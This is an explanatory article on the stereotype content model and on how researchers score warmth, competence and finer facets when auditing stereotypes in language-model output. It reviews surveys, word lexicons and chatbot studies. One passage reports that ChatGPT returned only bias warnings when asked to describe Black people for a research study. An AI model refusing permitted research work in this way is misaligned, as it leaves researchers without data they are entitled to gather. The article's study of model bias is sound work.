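# Warmth and competence as measures of stereotyping in machine-generated text

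## What the stereotype content model says

The stereotype content model is a theory in social psychology that people's beliefs about social groups vary mainly along two dimensions, warmth and competence. Warmth is how good a group's intentions seem, and competence is how able the group seems to carry them out. Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) set out the theory in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* after surveying Americans about some two dozen groups. Computing researchers have since used the two dimensions to study whether language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, describe some groups of people in stereotyped ways. They collect a model's descriptions of different groups, score each description for warmth and competence, and compare the groups.

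A small invented example shows why they use two scores. Suppose that someone asks a program for a one-line reference for each of two accountants and gets these:

- Maria is a generous, caring colleague who always makes time for others.
- David is a brilliant analyst who solves problems that defeat everyone else.

Both sentences are flattering, and neither has anything wrong with it on its own. But if the program writes Maria's sentence for most women and David's for most men, then over a thousand references, women come across as pleasant to have around and men as good at the job. A test for insults would miss this pattern, and so would a test of valence (how positive or negative a text is overall), because the two groups get equal amounts of praise and differ only in what they are praised for.

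A stereotype is a belief about what the members of a group are like, which people apply to individuals because they belong to the group. It can be favourable, or favourable in one respect and unfavourable in another. Warmth is the perceived goodness of a person's or group's intentions, and covers friendliness and honesty. Competence is the perceived ability to carry out those intentions, and covers skill and assertiveness. Both are perceptions, so a warmth score measures how kind people think a group is, whatever its members are like. Some psychologists split the two dimensions into narrower facets, and Abele, Ellemers and colleagues compare the stereotype content model with four rival models that divide social judgement differently.

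Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007), in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, trace warmth and competence to a problem that any social animal faces on meeting a stranger: it has to work out whether the stranger means well or ill, and then whether the stranger can act on that intention. The two dimensions also appear in much older experiments. In 1946 Solomon Asch gave students a list of traits describing a capable person and added either "warm" or "cold" to the list. Students imagined someone wise when the list included "warm", but someone sly when the same abilities were listed with "cold".

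### Competition, status and mixed stereotypes

Before 2002, social psychologists mostly studied how stereotyping works rather than what stereotypes contain, because the content seemed to change with the times. They also tended to treat prejudice as plain dislike. Fiske and her co-authors argued that stereotypes about a group are fairly predictable from its position in society, and that plain dislike is only one form of prejudice.

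In the stereotype content model, perceived competition lowers a group's perceived warmth. When people think that another group's gains come at their own expense, they infer that the group does not mean them well. Competitors include both successful rivals for jobs and university places and welfare recipients, whom many people see as using up resources that could have gone elsewhere.

Fiske and colleagues claim that perceived status raises perceived competence, because people who see a group with prestigious jobs and money conclude that its members must be able. They considered the possibility that resentful observers might instead decide that the rich inherited their money, got lucky or cheated. They predicted otherwise, reasoning that stereotypes help to justify the existing order, which looks more just if the people at the top deserve to be there.

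A group can have low status and compete with nobody, or have high status and compete hard. Many stereotypes are therefore mixed, as the paper's title claims, meaning high on one dimension and low on the other. The favourable half of a mixed stereotype often reinforces the unfavourable half and does not soften it. Praising a subordinate group as sweet rewards it for staying subordinate. Calling a rival group clever explains its success and makes its supposed ill will more alarming. In its starkest example, the paper argues that someone who agrees that Jews are extraordinarily clever is at least as likely to be a dangerous antisemite as to be free of prejudice.

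### How the surveys worked

The researchers asked 31 students and residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, to list the types of people into which society sorts its members. They drew up a list of 23 groups from the answers, adding several that interested them for theoretical reasons. Then 73 students and 38 other adults rated every group on scales from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). Four traits measured warmth (tolerant, warm, good-natured, sincere) and five measured competence (competent, confident, independent, competitive, intelligent). Participants also answered questions about status, such as how prestigious the group's jobs were, and competition, such as whether resources that went to the group were likely to come from "people like me".

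The instructions told respondents to report how American society sees each group, not what they themselves believed. This made it easier to give unflattering answers honestly and focused the survey on shared stereotypes, which people can know even if they reject them. Respondents may still have drifted back to their own opinions as the questionnaire went on, and the authors admit that the phrase "people like me" made this more likely. The authors looked for signs of drift by comparing the answers of White women, White men and members of ethnic minorities. Only 8% of the 280 comparisons showed a difference, which suggests that most people followed the instructions.

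Averaging the answers gives each group a warmth score and a competence score, which can be plotted as a point on a plane. The researchers used cluster analysis to sort nearby points into clusters. They repeated the exercise with 148 students and a new list of groups, all named by pilot respondents and including some to which the students belonged. They also dropped "competitive" and "independent" from the competence scale because those traits overlapped with the questions about competition. Five smaller samples, including Colorado undergraduates and residents of a Chicago retirement home, rated a short list of six groups.

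Mixed stereotypes were common in all of these samples, though how common depends on which groups are listed. In the first survey, 13 of the 23 groups had a clearly mixed stereotype among students, and 10 did among the other adults. On the list of groups that respondents had nominated, 9 of 24 did.

The evidence that status shapes judgments of competence is stronger than the evidence that competition shapes judgments of warmth. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Across the groups in the first survey, status and competence correlated at 0.98 among students and 0.97 among the other adults, so high that the researchers had to argue that the two were separate measures. Competition and warmth correlated at −0.68 and −0.53. Those figures use group averages, which smooth out disagreement between people. When the correlations were computed for each respondent and then averaged,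 competition and warmth correlated at only −0.22 among students and −0.11 among the other adults, while status and competence still correlated at 0.83 and 0.64. Surveys abroad gave similar results. Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2008), in *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception*, report average correlations of 0.77 between status and competence and −0.17 between competition and warmth across samples from 17 nations. They suspect that their questions about competition were too narrow, since they covered money and power but not clashes of values. The surveys cannot show whether that explanation is right.

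Correlations also don't show the direction of influence, since people might decide that a group is able and then assume that it must be doing well. To address this, an experiment described in the same review had students read about an invented ethnic group that was soon to arrive in the United States. The descriptions varied in whether the group's members held prestigious or low-status jobs at home, and in whether the group took power and resources from others or shared them. High status raised the students' ratings of competence and competition lowered their ratings of warmth, but neither affected the other rating. In a related study, two students played a trivia game as "boss" and "subordinate", and the perceived difference in competence appeared even though the experimenters had assigned the roles by shuffling cards.

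### The four combinations and their emotions

High or low warmth combined with high or low competence gives four types of stereotype, and Fiske and her co-authors predicted a different emotion for each. To test this, they asked 55 more students to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly society's view of each group would make them feel each of 24 emotions. The table shows those ratings beside the warmth and competence scores from the survey of 148 students.

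| Groups in the cluster | Warmth | Competence | Admiration | Pity | Envy | Contempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians, middle-class people, students, White people, women | 3.79 | 3.78 | 2.72 | 1.42 | 1.57 | 1.43 |
| Elderly people, physically and intellectually disabled people | 3.73 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 3.66 | 1.03 | 1.70 |
| Asians, educated people, Jews, men, professionals, rich people | 3.23 | 4.29 | 2.82 | 1.37 | 2.58 | 1.76 |
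| Homeless people, poor people, welfare recipients | 2.42 | 1.97 | 1.36 | 3.39 | 1.03 | 2.50 |
| Black people, blue-collar workers, gay men, Hispanics, Muslims, Native Americans, young people | 3.14 | 3.16 | 2.06 | 1.96 | 1.26 | 1.82 |

The model predicts that people admire groups they see as both warm and competent. Middle-class people are the standard example. This category includes society's reference groups, which most people belong to or would like to belong to. No group fell into this category until the researchers added their respondents' own groups to the list.

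Elderly people are the clearest example of a group seen as warm but not competent, and they attract pity. The stereotype also resists correction. In an experiment that Cuddy and colleagues describe, evidence that an elderly man was capable did not raise his competence ratings, and it made him seem less warm. Their account of working mothers resembles Maria's case. People who read about management consultants saw a mother as warmer and less competent than a woman without children, and were less willing to hire, promote or train her. Only the competence ratings predicted those decisions.

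The model predicts that groups seen as competent but not warm, such as rich people, will be envied. This cluster did draw more envy than any other, but it drew slightly more admiration than envy. "Cold" is also a strong word for what the students reported. The cluster's warmth score of 3.23 is above the midpoint of the scale and does not differ reliably from the score of the nondescript cluster in the bottom row. These groups scored lower on warmth than they did on competence, and were rated less warm than society's favourites.

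The model predicts contempt for groups seen as neither warm nor competent, such as homeless people, and they drew more of it than any other cluster. They drew even more pity than contempt, which the authors had not expected. In the experiment with invented immigrants, admiration, pity and envy each peaked for the predicted group, but the low-status, competitive group got no more contempt than the others, and less than some. Cuddy and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to admit to contempt, and point to the national survey, in which respondents did report it towards real groups of this type.

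The groups in the bottom row of the table fit none of the combinations, and at least one of them has middling scores because of averaging. Black people in general scored in the middle, but when the researchers asked separately about Black professionals and poor Black people, the professionals fell in the competent cluster and poor Black people fell in the same cluster as poor White people and welfare recipients. Women show a similar split. As a general category they are among the admired groups and are rated somewhat warmer than they are competent, but housewives scored far higher on warmth than on competence, and businesswomen scored far higher on competence than on warmth. Comparing "women" with "men" can therefore give a different answer from comparing two more specific groups.

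### From stereotypes to behaviour

Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2007) extended the model from feelings to actions in *The BIAS Map*. BIAS stands for "behaviors from intergroup affect and stereotypes". They classified behaviour towards a group as helpful or harmful, and as active or passive. Active behaviour is a deliberate effort for or against the group, while passive behaviour takes less effort but still has effects. Protecting people is active help and attacking them is active harm. Passive help includes working with a group because it is convenient, and passive harm includes excluding or neglecting its members.

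The prediction is that warmth governs active behaviour and competence governs passive behaviour. Intentions are urgent, so people act for those who seem to mean well and against those who do not. Competence suggests control over things worth having, so people associate with groups that have it and overlook groups that lack it. Each of the four combinations then gets two behaviours:

- Admired groups (warm and competent) receive active and passive help.
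- Pitied groups (warm, not competent) receive active help and passive harm. A care home looks after older people and also cuts them off from everyone else.
- Envied groups (competent, not warm) receive passive help and active harm. Neighbours buy from immigrant shopkeepers in ordinary times and may loot the same shops when order breaks down.
- Groups that people hold in contempt (neither warm nor competent) receive active and passive harm.

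The main test was a telephone survey of a representative sample of 571 adults in the 48 contiguous United States. It covered 20 groups, five for each combination. Each respondent rated four groups, one per combination, on status, competition, warmth, competence, the four emotions and the four kinds of behaviour. Two verbs represented each kind of behaviour: help and protect, attack and fight, cooperate with and associate with, exclude and demean. As in the earlier surveys, respondents reported how Americans in general treat each group.

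Across the 20 groups, warmth correlated at 0.73 with active help and at −0.55 with active harm. Competence correlated at 0.77 with passive help and at −0.68 with passive harm. Among individual respondents, the same four correlations were 0.47, −0.34, 0.64 and −0.50. All of them run in the predicted direction, but warmth and competence do not map onto active and passive behaviour as neatly as the theory predicts. At the individual level, warmth correlated more strongly with passive help (0.53), which the theory links to competence, than with active help (0.47).

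Emotions mostly predicted behaviour better than stereotypes did. Across groups, contempt correlated with active harm at 0.93, and admiration with passive help at 0.95. Seven of the eight predicted links between an emotion and a behaviour held up clearly. The exception was the link between envy and active harm, which correlated at 0.22, too weak to distinguish from chance with only 20 groups. A second correlational study indicated that envy leads to harm through anger, which would fit the paper's proposal that people harm envied groups mainly when a society is under strain.

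Two experiments with 350 participants in total tested whether stereotypes and emotions cause the behaviour, again using an invented immigrant group. One varied the group's reputation for warmth and competence. A reputation for warmth raised active help and lowered active harm, while a reputation for competence raised passive help and lowered passive harm, with differences of about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. The other experiment varied the emotion the group was said to arouse. The behaviours followed the predicted pattern, but more weakly for envy and pity than for admiration and contempt.

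Experiments therefore support the steps from status and competition to stereotypes, from stereotypes to behaviour, and from emotions to behaviour. The claim that emotions mediate the effect of stereotypes on behaviour rests on correlations in the surveys. All the studies measured behaviour by questionnaire, with respondents reporting how Americans treat a group or how people would probably treat an imaginary one, and none observed people actually helping or harming others. The studies also did not examine written descriptions, and whether their results support conclusions about machine-generated text is a separate question.

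### Four terms from computing

A *language model* is a program that computes the probability of each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers until the program predicts a very large collection of human writing well, and then usually train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. To generate text, the program picks a next word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This choice usually involves chance, so the same request can produce a different description each time. The collection includes people's stereotypes, which is the main reason to expect some of them in the output.

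An *embedding* is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents a word or a sentence. Words or sentences with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. A program learns the numbers from the contexts in which words appear. "Kind" and "gentle" appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings are similar.

*Cosine similarity* measures how close two embeddings are by comparing their directions. Multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results, then divide by the product of the two lists' lengths:

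cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. In a made-up example with two numbers per embedding, "kind" is (3, 4), "gentle" is (4, 3) and "skilled" is (4, −3). Each has length 5, since √(9 + 16) = 5. For "kind" and "gentle", the sum of the products is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Dividing by the product of the lengths, 5 × 5 = 25, gives a similarity of 0.96, so the two lists point in almost the same direction. For "kind" and "skilled", the sum is 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0, so the similarity is 0. Two lists that point in opposite directions score −1. Doubling every number in a list doesn't change its similarity to another list, because the sum and the length both double.

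*Representational harm* is harm done to a group by the way it is portrayed, as distinct from harm done by denying people a job, a loan or a service. If a program keeps producing references like Maria's for women and David's for men, it can cause representational harm even if no employer reads them. If an employer does read them and promotes David instead of Maria, she has also lost a promotion.

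## Choosing which dimensions to measure

Auditors usually score descriptions for warmth and competence, and these two scores were enough to tell Maria's reference from David's. But each score averages two components, and a description can be high on one and low on the other. People who describe groups in their own words also mention many things that fall under neither warmth nor competence. Some psychologists have argued that warmth is not one of the main dimensions of stereotypes.

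### The four facets

*Spontaneous stereotypes* (Caldera and Mosso, 2026) studies how Italians describe southern Italians. It defines the four facets as the psychologist Andrea Abele and others did in 2016. Warmth consists of sociability (friendliness) and morality (honesty and reliability). Competence consists of ability (skill and effectiveness) and assertiveness (ambition and self-confidence).

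Averaging sociability and morality into one warmth score can hide differences between stereotypes. On a five-point scale, a charming swindler might get 5 for sociability and 1 for morality, while a surly but honest mechanic gets the reverse, so both average 3. If a program described one group as likeable but dishonest and another as honest but unfriendly, an audit that looked only at average warmth would find no difference between them. Averaging ability and assertiveness into one competence score causes the same problem, because a skilled but timid clerk can get the same score as an assertive boss who knows very little.

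Southern Italians are a real example of this. Caldera and Mosso asked 245 Italians aged 18 to 35 which words people commonly use for southerners, and then how most people in their society would rate southerners on 12 traits, three for each facet. The average ratings were 4.45 for sociability, 2.72 for morality, 2.16 for ability and 2.87 for assertiveness. Averaging sociability and morality gives a warmth score of about 3.6, well above the midpoint of 3, which agrees with earlier studies that found southerners stereotyped as warm but not competent. But the average obscures a stereotype of dishonesty that was clear in the free answers, where "mafia" appeared 32 times, compared with 47 for "warm" and 40 for "welcoming". In this sample, ratings of morality correlated more strongly with ratings of ability (0.44) than with ratings of sociability (0.18), the other half of warmth.

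Morality also seems to count for more than sociability when people judge a group. Nicolas, Bai and Fiske review several supporting findings in *A Spontaneous Stereotype Content Model*. Overall impressions of a person follow perceived morality more closely than perceived sociability, and people prioritize moral information when learning about a stranger. People also report that their own group's morality matters more to them than its sociability or competence.

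Language models show a similar gap between morality and sociability. *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) asked three models how positively American society views each of 87 groups, and compared the answers with the words the models used to describe those groups. The ratings correlated weakly with how moral the words made a group seem (0.24, 0.21 and 0.17, depending on the model) and with how sociable they made it seem (0.09, 0.10 and 0.03). In every model, the correlation for morality was at least twice as large. A warmth score in which "cheerful" can offset "dishonest" therefore probably understates the damage to a group's reputation.

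A high competence score can come from praise or from complaints, because competence includes both ability and assertiveness. Calling someone able is nearly always a compliment, but calling them assertive may not be, since "confident" and "aggressive" both count as high assertiveness. In the free descriptions that Nicolas, Bai and Fiske collected from Americans, direction (whether a word indicates high or low) and valence correlated above 0.73 for ability but at only 0.41 for assertiveness.

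### Doubts about the rating scales

The standard questionnaires mix the facets. Of the traits in the first survey by Fiske and colleagues, "sincere" belongs to morality and "good-natured" to sociability, while "intelligent" belongs to ability and "confident" to assertiveness. Averaging these traits is legitimate only if people's ratings of them rise and fall together.

Caldera and Mosso compared the four facets with the two broad dimensions using confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a proposed grouping of traits accounts for the correlations between people's ratings. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit, the four facets scored 0.98 and the two dimensions scored 0.64. The four-facet version fit even better after they removed "competitive" and "confident", which did not correlate reliably with the other traits.

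The Italian ratings also did not support the stereotype content model's account of where stereotypes come from. Perceived cooperation between north and south, which should go with warmth, was uncorrelated with sociability (0.005) and only slightly correlated with morality (0.13), but its correlation with ability was 0.23. Perceived status, which should predict competence, had no reliable relation to ability.

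These results come from one target group and from volunteers whom the researchers recruited through other participants. They also come from comparing respondents with one another, whereas the strongest evidence for the model comes from comparing groups. This difference may also affect how many dimensions are needed. Caldera and Mosso draw on Abele and colleagues' comparison of rival models to argue that two broad dimensions can be enough when people judge many groups at once, while judgments of a single group are more detailed. A poor fit for Southern Italians therefore does not show that two scores are too few for ranking 23 groups.

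### The case for beliefs instead of warmth

Koch, Imhoff and colleagues (2016) raised a more basic objection in *The ABC of Stereotypes About Groups*. Surveys in the tradition of Fiske and colleagues had people rate groups on little besides warmth and competence, so they could hardly have found that people think about groups in some other way. In *Good is generally more alike than bad in the information ecology*, Koch (2016) compares this to having people rate cars only on top speed and number of airbags. The ratings would give every car a place on a plane, but they wouldn't show that people compare cars in those terms. He adds that the instructions for naming groups gave ethnicity, gender and occupation as examples, which made people more likely to name some kinds of group than others.

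The researchers therefore began without any rating scales. In their first study, 213 Americans each named 40 social groups without being given examples, and the researchers kept the 80 groups that more than a tenth of them had named. Another 843 people each rated how similar the groups were in 80 of the 3,160 possible pairs, without being told in what respect to compare them. Someone thinking of warmth will probably rate nurses and lawyers as different, while someone thinking of competence will rate them as similar, so the ratings reveal which dimensions people use unprompted.

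Multidimensional scaling, a technique that turns similarity ratings into a map with similar groups close together, produced a flat map that kept 73% of the variation in the ratings. To work out what its directions meant, the researchers had 620 more people rate the groups on 24 scales, such as "unfriendly–friendly" and "traditional–modern". Most of the scales fell into three bundles:

- Agency: powerful, wealthy, high-status, dominating, confident and competitive, as against their opposites.
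- Beliefs: modern, science-oriented, alternative and liberal, as against traditional, religious, conventional and conservative.
- Communion, which is warmth under another name: trustworthy, sincere, likable, benevolent, warm and altruistic, as against their opposites.

For each bundle, they then looked for the straight line across the map along which the groups' positions best matched their ratings. Averaged across the paper's maps, the correlation was 0.84 for agency and 0.88 for beliefs, but only 0.21 for warmth. Warmth instead correlated with closeness to the centre of the map, at 0.58. Participants saw groups with average agency and beliefs as warm, and groups at the edges, such as managers, homeless people, punks and religious people, as cold. Seven studies with 4,451 participants in the United States and Germany supported this agency-beliefs-communion (ABC) model. In some of them, participants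 arranged the groups on a screen, placing similar ones close together.

In the ABC model, agency mostly covers power and money rather than competence. The scales for "competent", "smart" and "skillful" dropped out of the analysis because they did not fit cleanly into a single set of scales. The stereotype content model treats status as a cause of perceived competence, not as part of the stereotype. An auditor who used the ABC model would therefore measure whether a text makes a group sound rich and powerful rather than whether it makes the group sound capable.

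### Why warmth went missing

The warmth and competence camp had evidence that its two dimensions predict how people feel about groups and treat them, but this did not explain why warmth was absent from the maps. In 2020 the two camps published joint studies to settle the matter. *Groups' warmth is a personal matter*, by Koch, Imhoff, Fiske and colleagues, traces the discrepancy to averaging different people's ratings. Suppose that one person rates men 0 and women 100 for warmth, and another person does the reverse. Both groups average 50, so the averages show no difference in warmth even though both people were thinking of it.

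To test whether people disagree about warmth in this way, the researchers had 715 people in four places rate groups that others from the same society had named. Each person rated every group twice on one dimension, so the researchers could separate real disagreement from inconsistency. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings came from differences that raters agreed existed between the groups.

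| Raters | Agency | Beliefs | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 55% | 46% | 16% |
| Germany | 55% | 54% | 17% |
| Tamil Nadu, India | 36% | 13% | 6% |
| South Africa | 30% | 31% | 10% |

In all four places, people agreed least about warmth. In Tamil Nadu, where most of the groups were castes, they agreed hardly more about the groups' beliefs, so the claim that progressive and conservative beliefs organise stereotypes may not generalise as well as the claim about agency.

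Raters disagree about warmth partly because they rate groups that resemble them as warmer. Among 291 Americans, the estimated warmth of a group rose from 3.2 to 5.7 on a ten-point scale as its perceived beliefs went from the opposite of the rater's own to the same. In a follow-up experiment, people named groups they did not belong to, ranging from very traditional to very modern, and then rated them. Estimated warmth rose from 2.4 for the least similar groups to 7.2 for the most similar. Because participants picked the groups themselves, those groups may also have differed in other ways. There was a weaker effect in the opposite direction, in which people who started by naming trustworthy groups rated those groups' beliefs as closer to their own.

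The last two studies applied both methods of analysis to the same data. In them, 389 people arranged 30 groups on a screen by similarity and then rated them. When the researchers averaged across people before computing correlations, they reproduced the 2016 result. Agency and beliefs correlated with the map at 0.89 or more, and warmth at 0.59 in one study and 0.39 in the other. When they computed each person's correlations first and then averaged them, the three dimensions had similar correlations, from 0.46 to 0.54 in one study and from 0.53 to 0.59 in the other. A random arrangement of 30 groups would give about 0.25, so these figures somewhat overstate how strongly the dimensions are related to the arrangements. The ABC camp conceded that people use warmth spontaneously, and the warmth and competence camp conceded the same for beliefs.

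The choice of dimensions affects any audit that compares a model's stereotypes with people's. People within a society largely agree on which groups are powerful, so auditors can survey almost anyone for the comparison. They agree less on which groups are warm, so an auditor measuring warmth has to specify whose views to compare with the model's.

### What people write without a scale

Similarity maps show how people sort groups, but an audit examines the words in a text. Nicolas, Bai and Fiske collected the words people use to describe groups. In their first study, 400 Americans each saw six of 43 groups and wrote six characteristics that came to mind for each. The researchers sorted the answers by computer, using word lists for about 14 dimensions, and the lists covered 86% of the answers.

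The four facets were the most common topics: morality with 18.5% of answers, sociability with 16.2%, ability with 15.7% and assertiveness with 14.1%. Emotion and status had about 9% each, appearance 7%, health 5% and beliefs 4%. The remainder went to deviance (how unusual a group seems), occupation, geography, membership of other social groups and a few minor topics. Beliefs therefore rarely came up when people described groups, though they had mattered a lot when people sorted them. The mix also depends on how much people write. In a second study, 250 people gave a single quick answer each time they saw one of 87 groups. Sociability fell to 11.6% and ability rose to 18%, because words about ability tend to come early and words about sociability late. A further study in Spain and Colombia reproduced most of the patterns.

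For some groups, the two standard scales don't capture what people mainly have in mind. People rated poor people and obese people among the lowest on both warmth and competence, but when they described these groups freely, they wrote comparatively often about appearance, health and emotions. More subtly, doctors and nurses both get high ratings on both scales, but people write mostly about competence when describing doctors and warmth when describing nurses. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, treat this difference in prevalence as a separate measure from direction.

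Ratings of warmth, competence, beliefs and status explained 47.5% of the variation in how positively people thought society viewed the groups. Adding embeddings, which represent the meaning of each free answer as 512 numbers, raised this to 54.5%. The free answers therefore contain more than these four scales capture, but this doesn't establish that 14 is the right number of dimensions. The researchers say the dimensions could be divided further.

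Morality's high share is also open to question. In a third study, participants sorted their own answers into six dimensions or "no match" and put only about 8% under morality, roughly half the share that the word lists gave it. The label they had to choose, "trustworthy/honest" or its opposite, is narrower than the word list, but some of the words that an automatic count puts under morality evidently meant something else to the people who wrote them.

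### The same scheme in chatbots

In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan gave the task to ChatGPT 3.5, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3. ChatGPT and Mixtral were trained as chatbots, while the version of Llama 3 was a base model, which only continues text and has had less training to avoid offence. They used 1,366 terms for 87 groups, such as "wealthy" and "millionaire" for rich people. For each term, they asked the models for 50 single-word characteristics that most Americans would think describe the group. Where possible, they set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero.

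The table shows the share of words on each dimension, next to the shares from human surveys about the same groups. One word can count under several dimensions.

| Dimension | People | ChatGPT 3.5 | Mixtral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 17.7% | 20.9% | 17.7% | 16.8% |
| Assertiveness | 14.2% | 19.9% | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| Morality | 15.8% | 17.0% | 17.3% | 24.7% |
| Sociability | 15.7% | 12.5% | 12.3% | 17.6% |
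| Status | 9.4% | 9.4% | 9.3% | 6.0% |
| Beliefs | 6.9% | 10.2% | 8.0% | 6.6% |
| Appearance | 8.0% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Emotion | 7.6% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 7.1% |
| Health | 3.3% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| Deviance | 3.8% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Occupation | 2.3% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 1.5% |
| Social groups | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Geography | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Other | 2.2% | 3.4% | 4.3% | 2.8% |

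All the dimensions together covered 88% to 94% of the words, depending on the model. Warmth and competence alone covered about 54% for ChatGPT and Mixtral and 63% for Llama 3. An audit with only those two scores would therefore leave out more than a third of each model's words.

The models' shares correlated with the human ones at 0.94 to 0.96, though much of that comes from the four facets having large shares in every set of answers. The models differed from people more in the direction of their answers than in the dimensions they covered. Morality words leaned slightly negative in the human answers (−0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1) and in Llama 3's (−0.14), but positive in ChatGPT's (0.30) and Mixtral's (0.45). Chatbot training is a likely reason, though the developers disclose too little about it to be sure.

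Some differences between groups lay outside warmth and competence. ChatGPT described heterosexual people with words like "normal" and "average", which fall under the dimension of deviance, while its words for gay people were more often about belonging to a social category. For Black people, ChatGPT returned only warnings about bias, so the researchers had to leave the group out of its results. Sociability words were more common later in the lists, as they are in people's responses, rising from 7.8% of the first words to 17.5% of the fiftieth.

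The published version of the study, *What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2025), adds ChatGPT 4.5 and reports that the word lists predict what the models write in an unrelated task, telling stories about members of the groups. Asking for the model's "personal" view instead of the view of most Americans produced largely the same dimensions, although some prompts and models differed in how often particular dimensions came up. The list of dimensions therefore seems more likely to hold for other models and prompts than the exact shares in the table, which come from three older models and one prompt.

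### Two scores, four or fourteen

Scoring only warmth and competence makes it easier to relate an audit to the research on emotions and behaviour, nearly all of which uses these two dimensions without subdividing them. Two scores also suit short texts, because a one-line reference may contain only three or four descriptive words. Dividing those among many dimensions would leave most scores based on one word or none.

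For longer texts, the four facets are usually the better choice. An auditor who has scored them can still average them into warmth and competence, but can't recover the facets from the averages. Facet scores can also show that a group is portrayed as likeable but dishonest, and they keep "aggressive" from counting as praise for a group's competence. However, each score rests on less evidence, and methods of scoring text are more accurate on some facets than on others.

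Status and beliefs are worth adding when the groups are social classes, religions or political camps, since people sort groups by these dimensions even when they seldom mention them. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2024) measured both, along with the four facets, for ten occupations in sentences written by paid volunteers, sentences generated by ChatGPT and social media posts.

The full set of 14 is most useful for groups whose stereotypes concern other dimensions, such as disabled people (health) or immigrants (geography), and for a first look at a model when the auditor doesn't know what to expect. Its rarer dimensions take a lot of text to measure. Geography, for example, makes up 2% of ChatGPT's words, or one word in a list of 50. Using more dimensions also makes false positives more likely. Comparing each of 87 groups with the average on 14 dimensions takes 1,218 tests, and at the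 usual 5% threshold about 61 of them would come out positive even if the model treated every group alike. An auditor can guard against this by correcting for the number of tests, or by treating the first results as tentative and checking them on newly generated text.

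## Scoring text by counting words

Once an auditor has chosen the dimensions, the simplest way to score a description is to count the words related to each one. This requires a lexicon, which is a list of words with a score or label for each dimension, and a short program that looks up every word of the text. This method runs on a laptop, gives the same result every time and lets anyone check which words produced a score. But it ignores word order, so the score doesn't reflect things like who a sentence is about.

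Two English lexicons cover warmth in detail. Psychologists built one by taking the words on their own questionnaires and automatically adding related words. For the other, hundreds of people recruited online rated words one at a time.

### Dictionaries built from questionnaires

In *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method*, Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2021) describe the word lists they later used to sort people's free descriptions of groups. They began by collecting the words psychologists use to measure the four facets, as well as status and political and religious beliefs, and added any missing opposites. This gave 341 seed words, each labelled with a dimension and a direction.

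These seed words were far too few. When 201 Americans wrote ten words about each of five groups, the seed words matched only 20.2% of the answers. For example, the morality list included "thief" but not "robber."

To fill the gaps, the researchers used WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. It has a separate entry for each sense of a word, so they could start from "warm" meaning friendly and leave out "warm" meaning heated. They picked 455 senses of the seed words by hand, and a program then gathered synonyms, antonyms and other related words. They also checked the answers that still had no match and added lists for topics they had missed. This produced 14,449 words in 28 lists. The later studies merged some of these lists to get about 14 dimensions. The table shows the lists for the four facets.

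| Facet | High seed words | Low seed words | Words in final list | High | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociability | friendly, outgoing | unfriendly, shy | 1,210 | 505 | 430 |
| Morality | sincere, fair | insincere, unfair | 2,523 | 477 | 1,865 |
| Ability | intelligent, educated | unintelligent, uneducated | 999 | 611 | 303 |
| Assertiveness | confident, independent | diffident, dependent | 774 | 453 | 269 |

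The remaining words in each list concern the facet but have no clear direction. "High" doesn't always mean "good", as "aggressive" shows.

The full lists matched 77% of the answers used to build them and 84% of the answers in a new survey. Both figures are for short answers about groups, so coverage of other kinds of text, such as stories, needs a separate check.

A word list can match many words and still produce scores that disagree with what people mean. In one test, 251 people wrote seven words on how society views each of four groups, then rated the same groups on ordinary scales. Scores from the word lists correlated with the ratings at 0.36 for warmth and 0.30 for competence. In another test, two people read 500 newspaper obituaries and rated the person described in each. The word-list scores correlated with their ratings at 0.34 for sociability, 0.26 for morality, 0.39 for ability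 and 0.29 for assertiveness.

These correlations are modest partly because the readers' ratings were noisy. The reliability of the two readers' combined ratings was between 0.28 and 0.51 for the four facets, where 1 is perfect, so even a flawless measure could not correlate with them at much more than 0.5 to 0.7. Obituaries also contain little criticism, which leaves less variation to detect. Still, a correlation of about 0.3 means that a single text's score is a poor guide to how a reader would judge it. Averages over many texts are safer, because errors unrelated to the group tend to cancel out.

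In a further test, 245 people rated how well six random words from a list fitted each of 12 topics. For most lists, the intended topic clearly scored highest. But words from the sociability list scored 3.69 for sociability and 3.46 for emotion, and words from the assertiveness list scored 3.40 for assertiveness and 3.27 for emotion. Neither gap was reliable after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. A text full of emotion words may therefore get a high count for sociability even if it contains little about how friendly anyone is.

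Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2024), in *How Does Stereotype Content Differ across Data Sources?*, compared counting words from the lists with an embedding method whose axes they tuned using the same lists. They used both methods to score adjectives that people had written about ten occupations, then checked which method's ranking of the occupations was closer to the ranking from the rating scales. The embedding method did better on most dimensions, but not on assertiveness.

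### Ratings of 26,000 words

Automatically adding synonyms to a word list assumes that words with similar meanings have similar warmth, which is often false. "Slender" and "skinny" describe much the same body, but only "slender" is a compliment. Mohammad (2025) uses this example in *Words of Warmth* to argue for having people rate every word.

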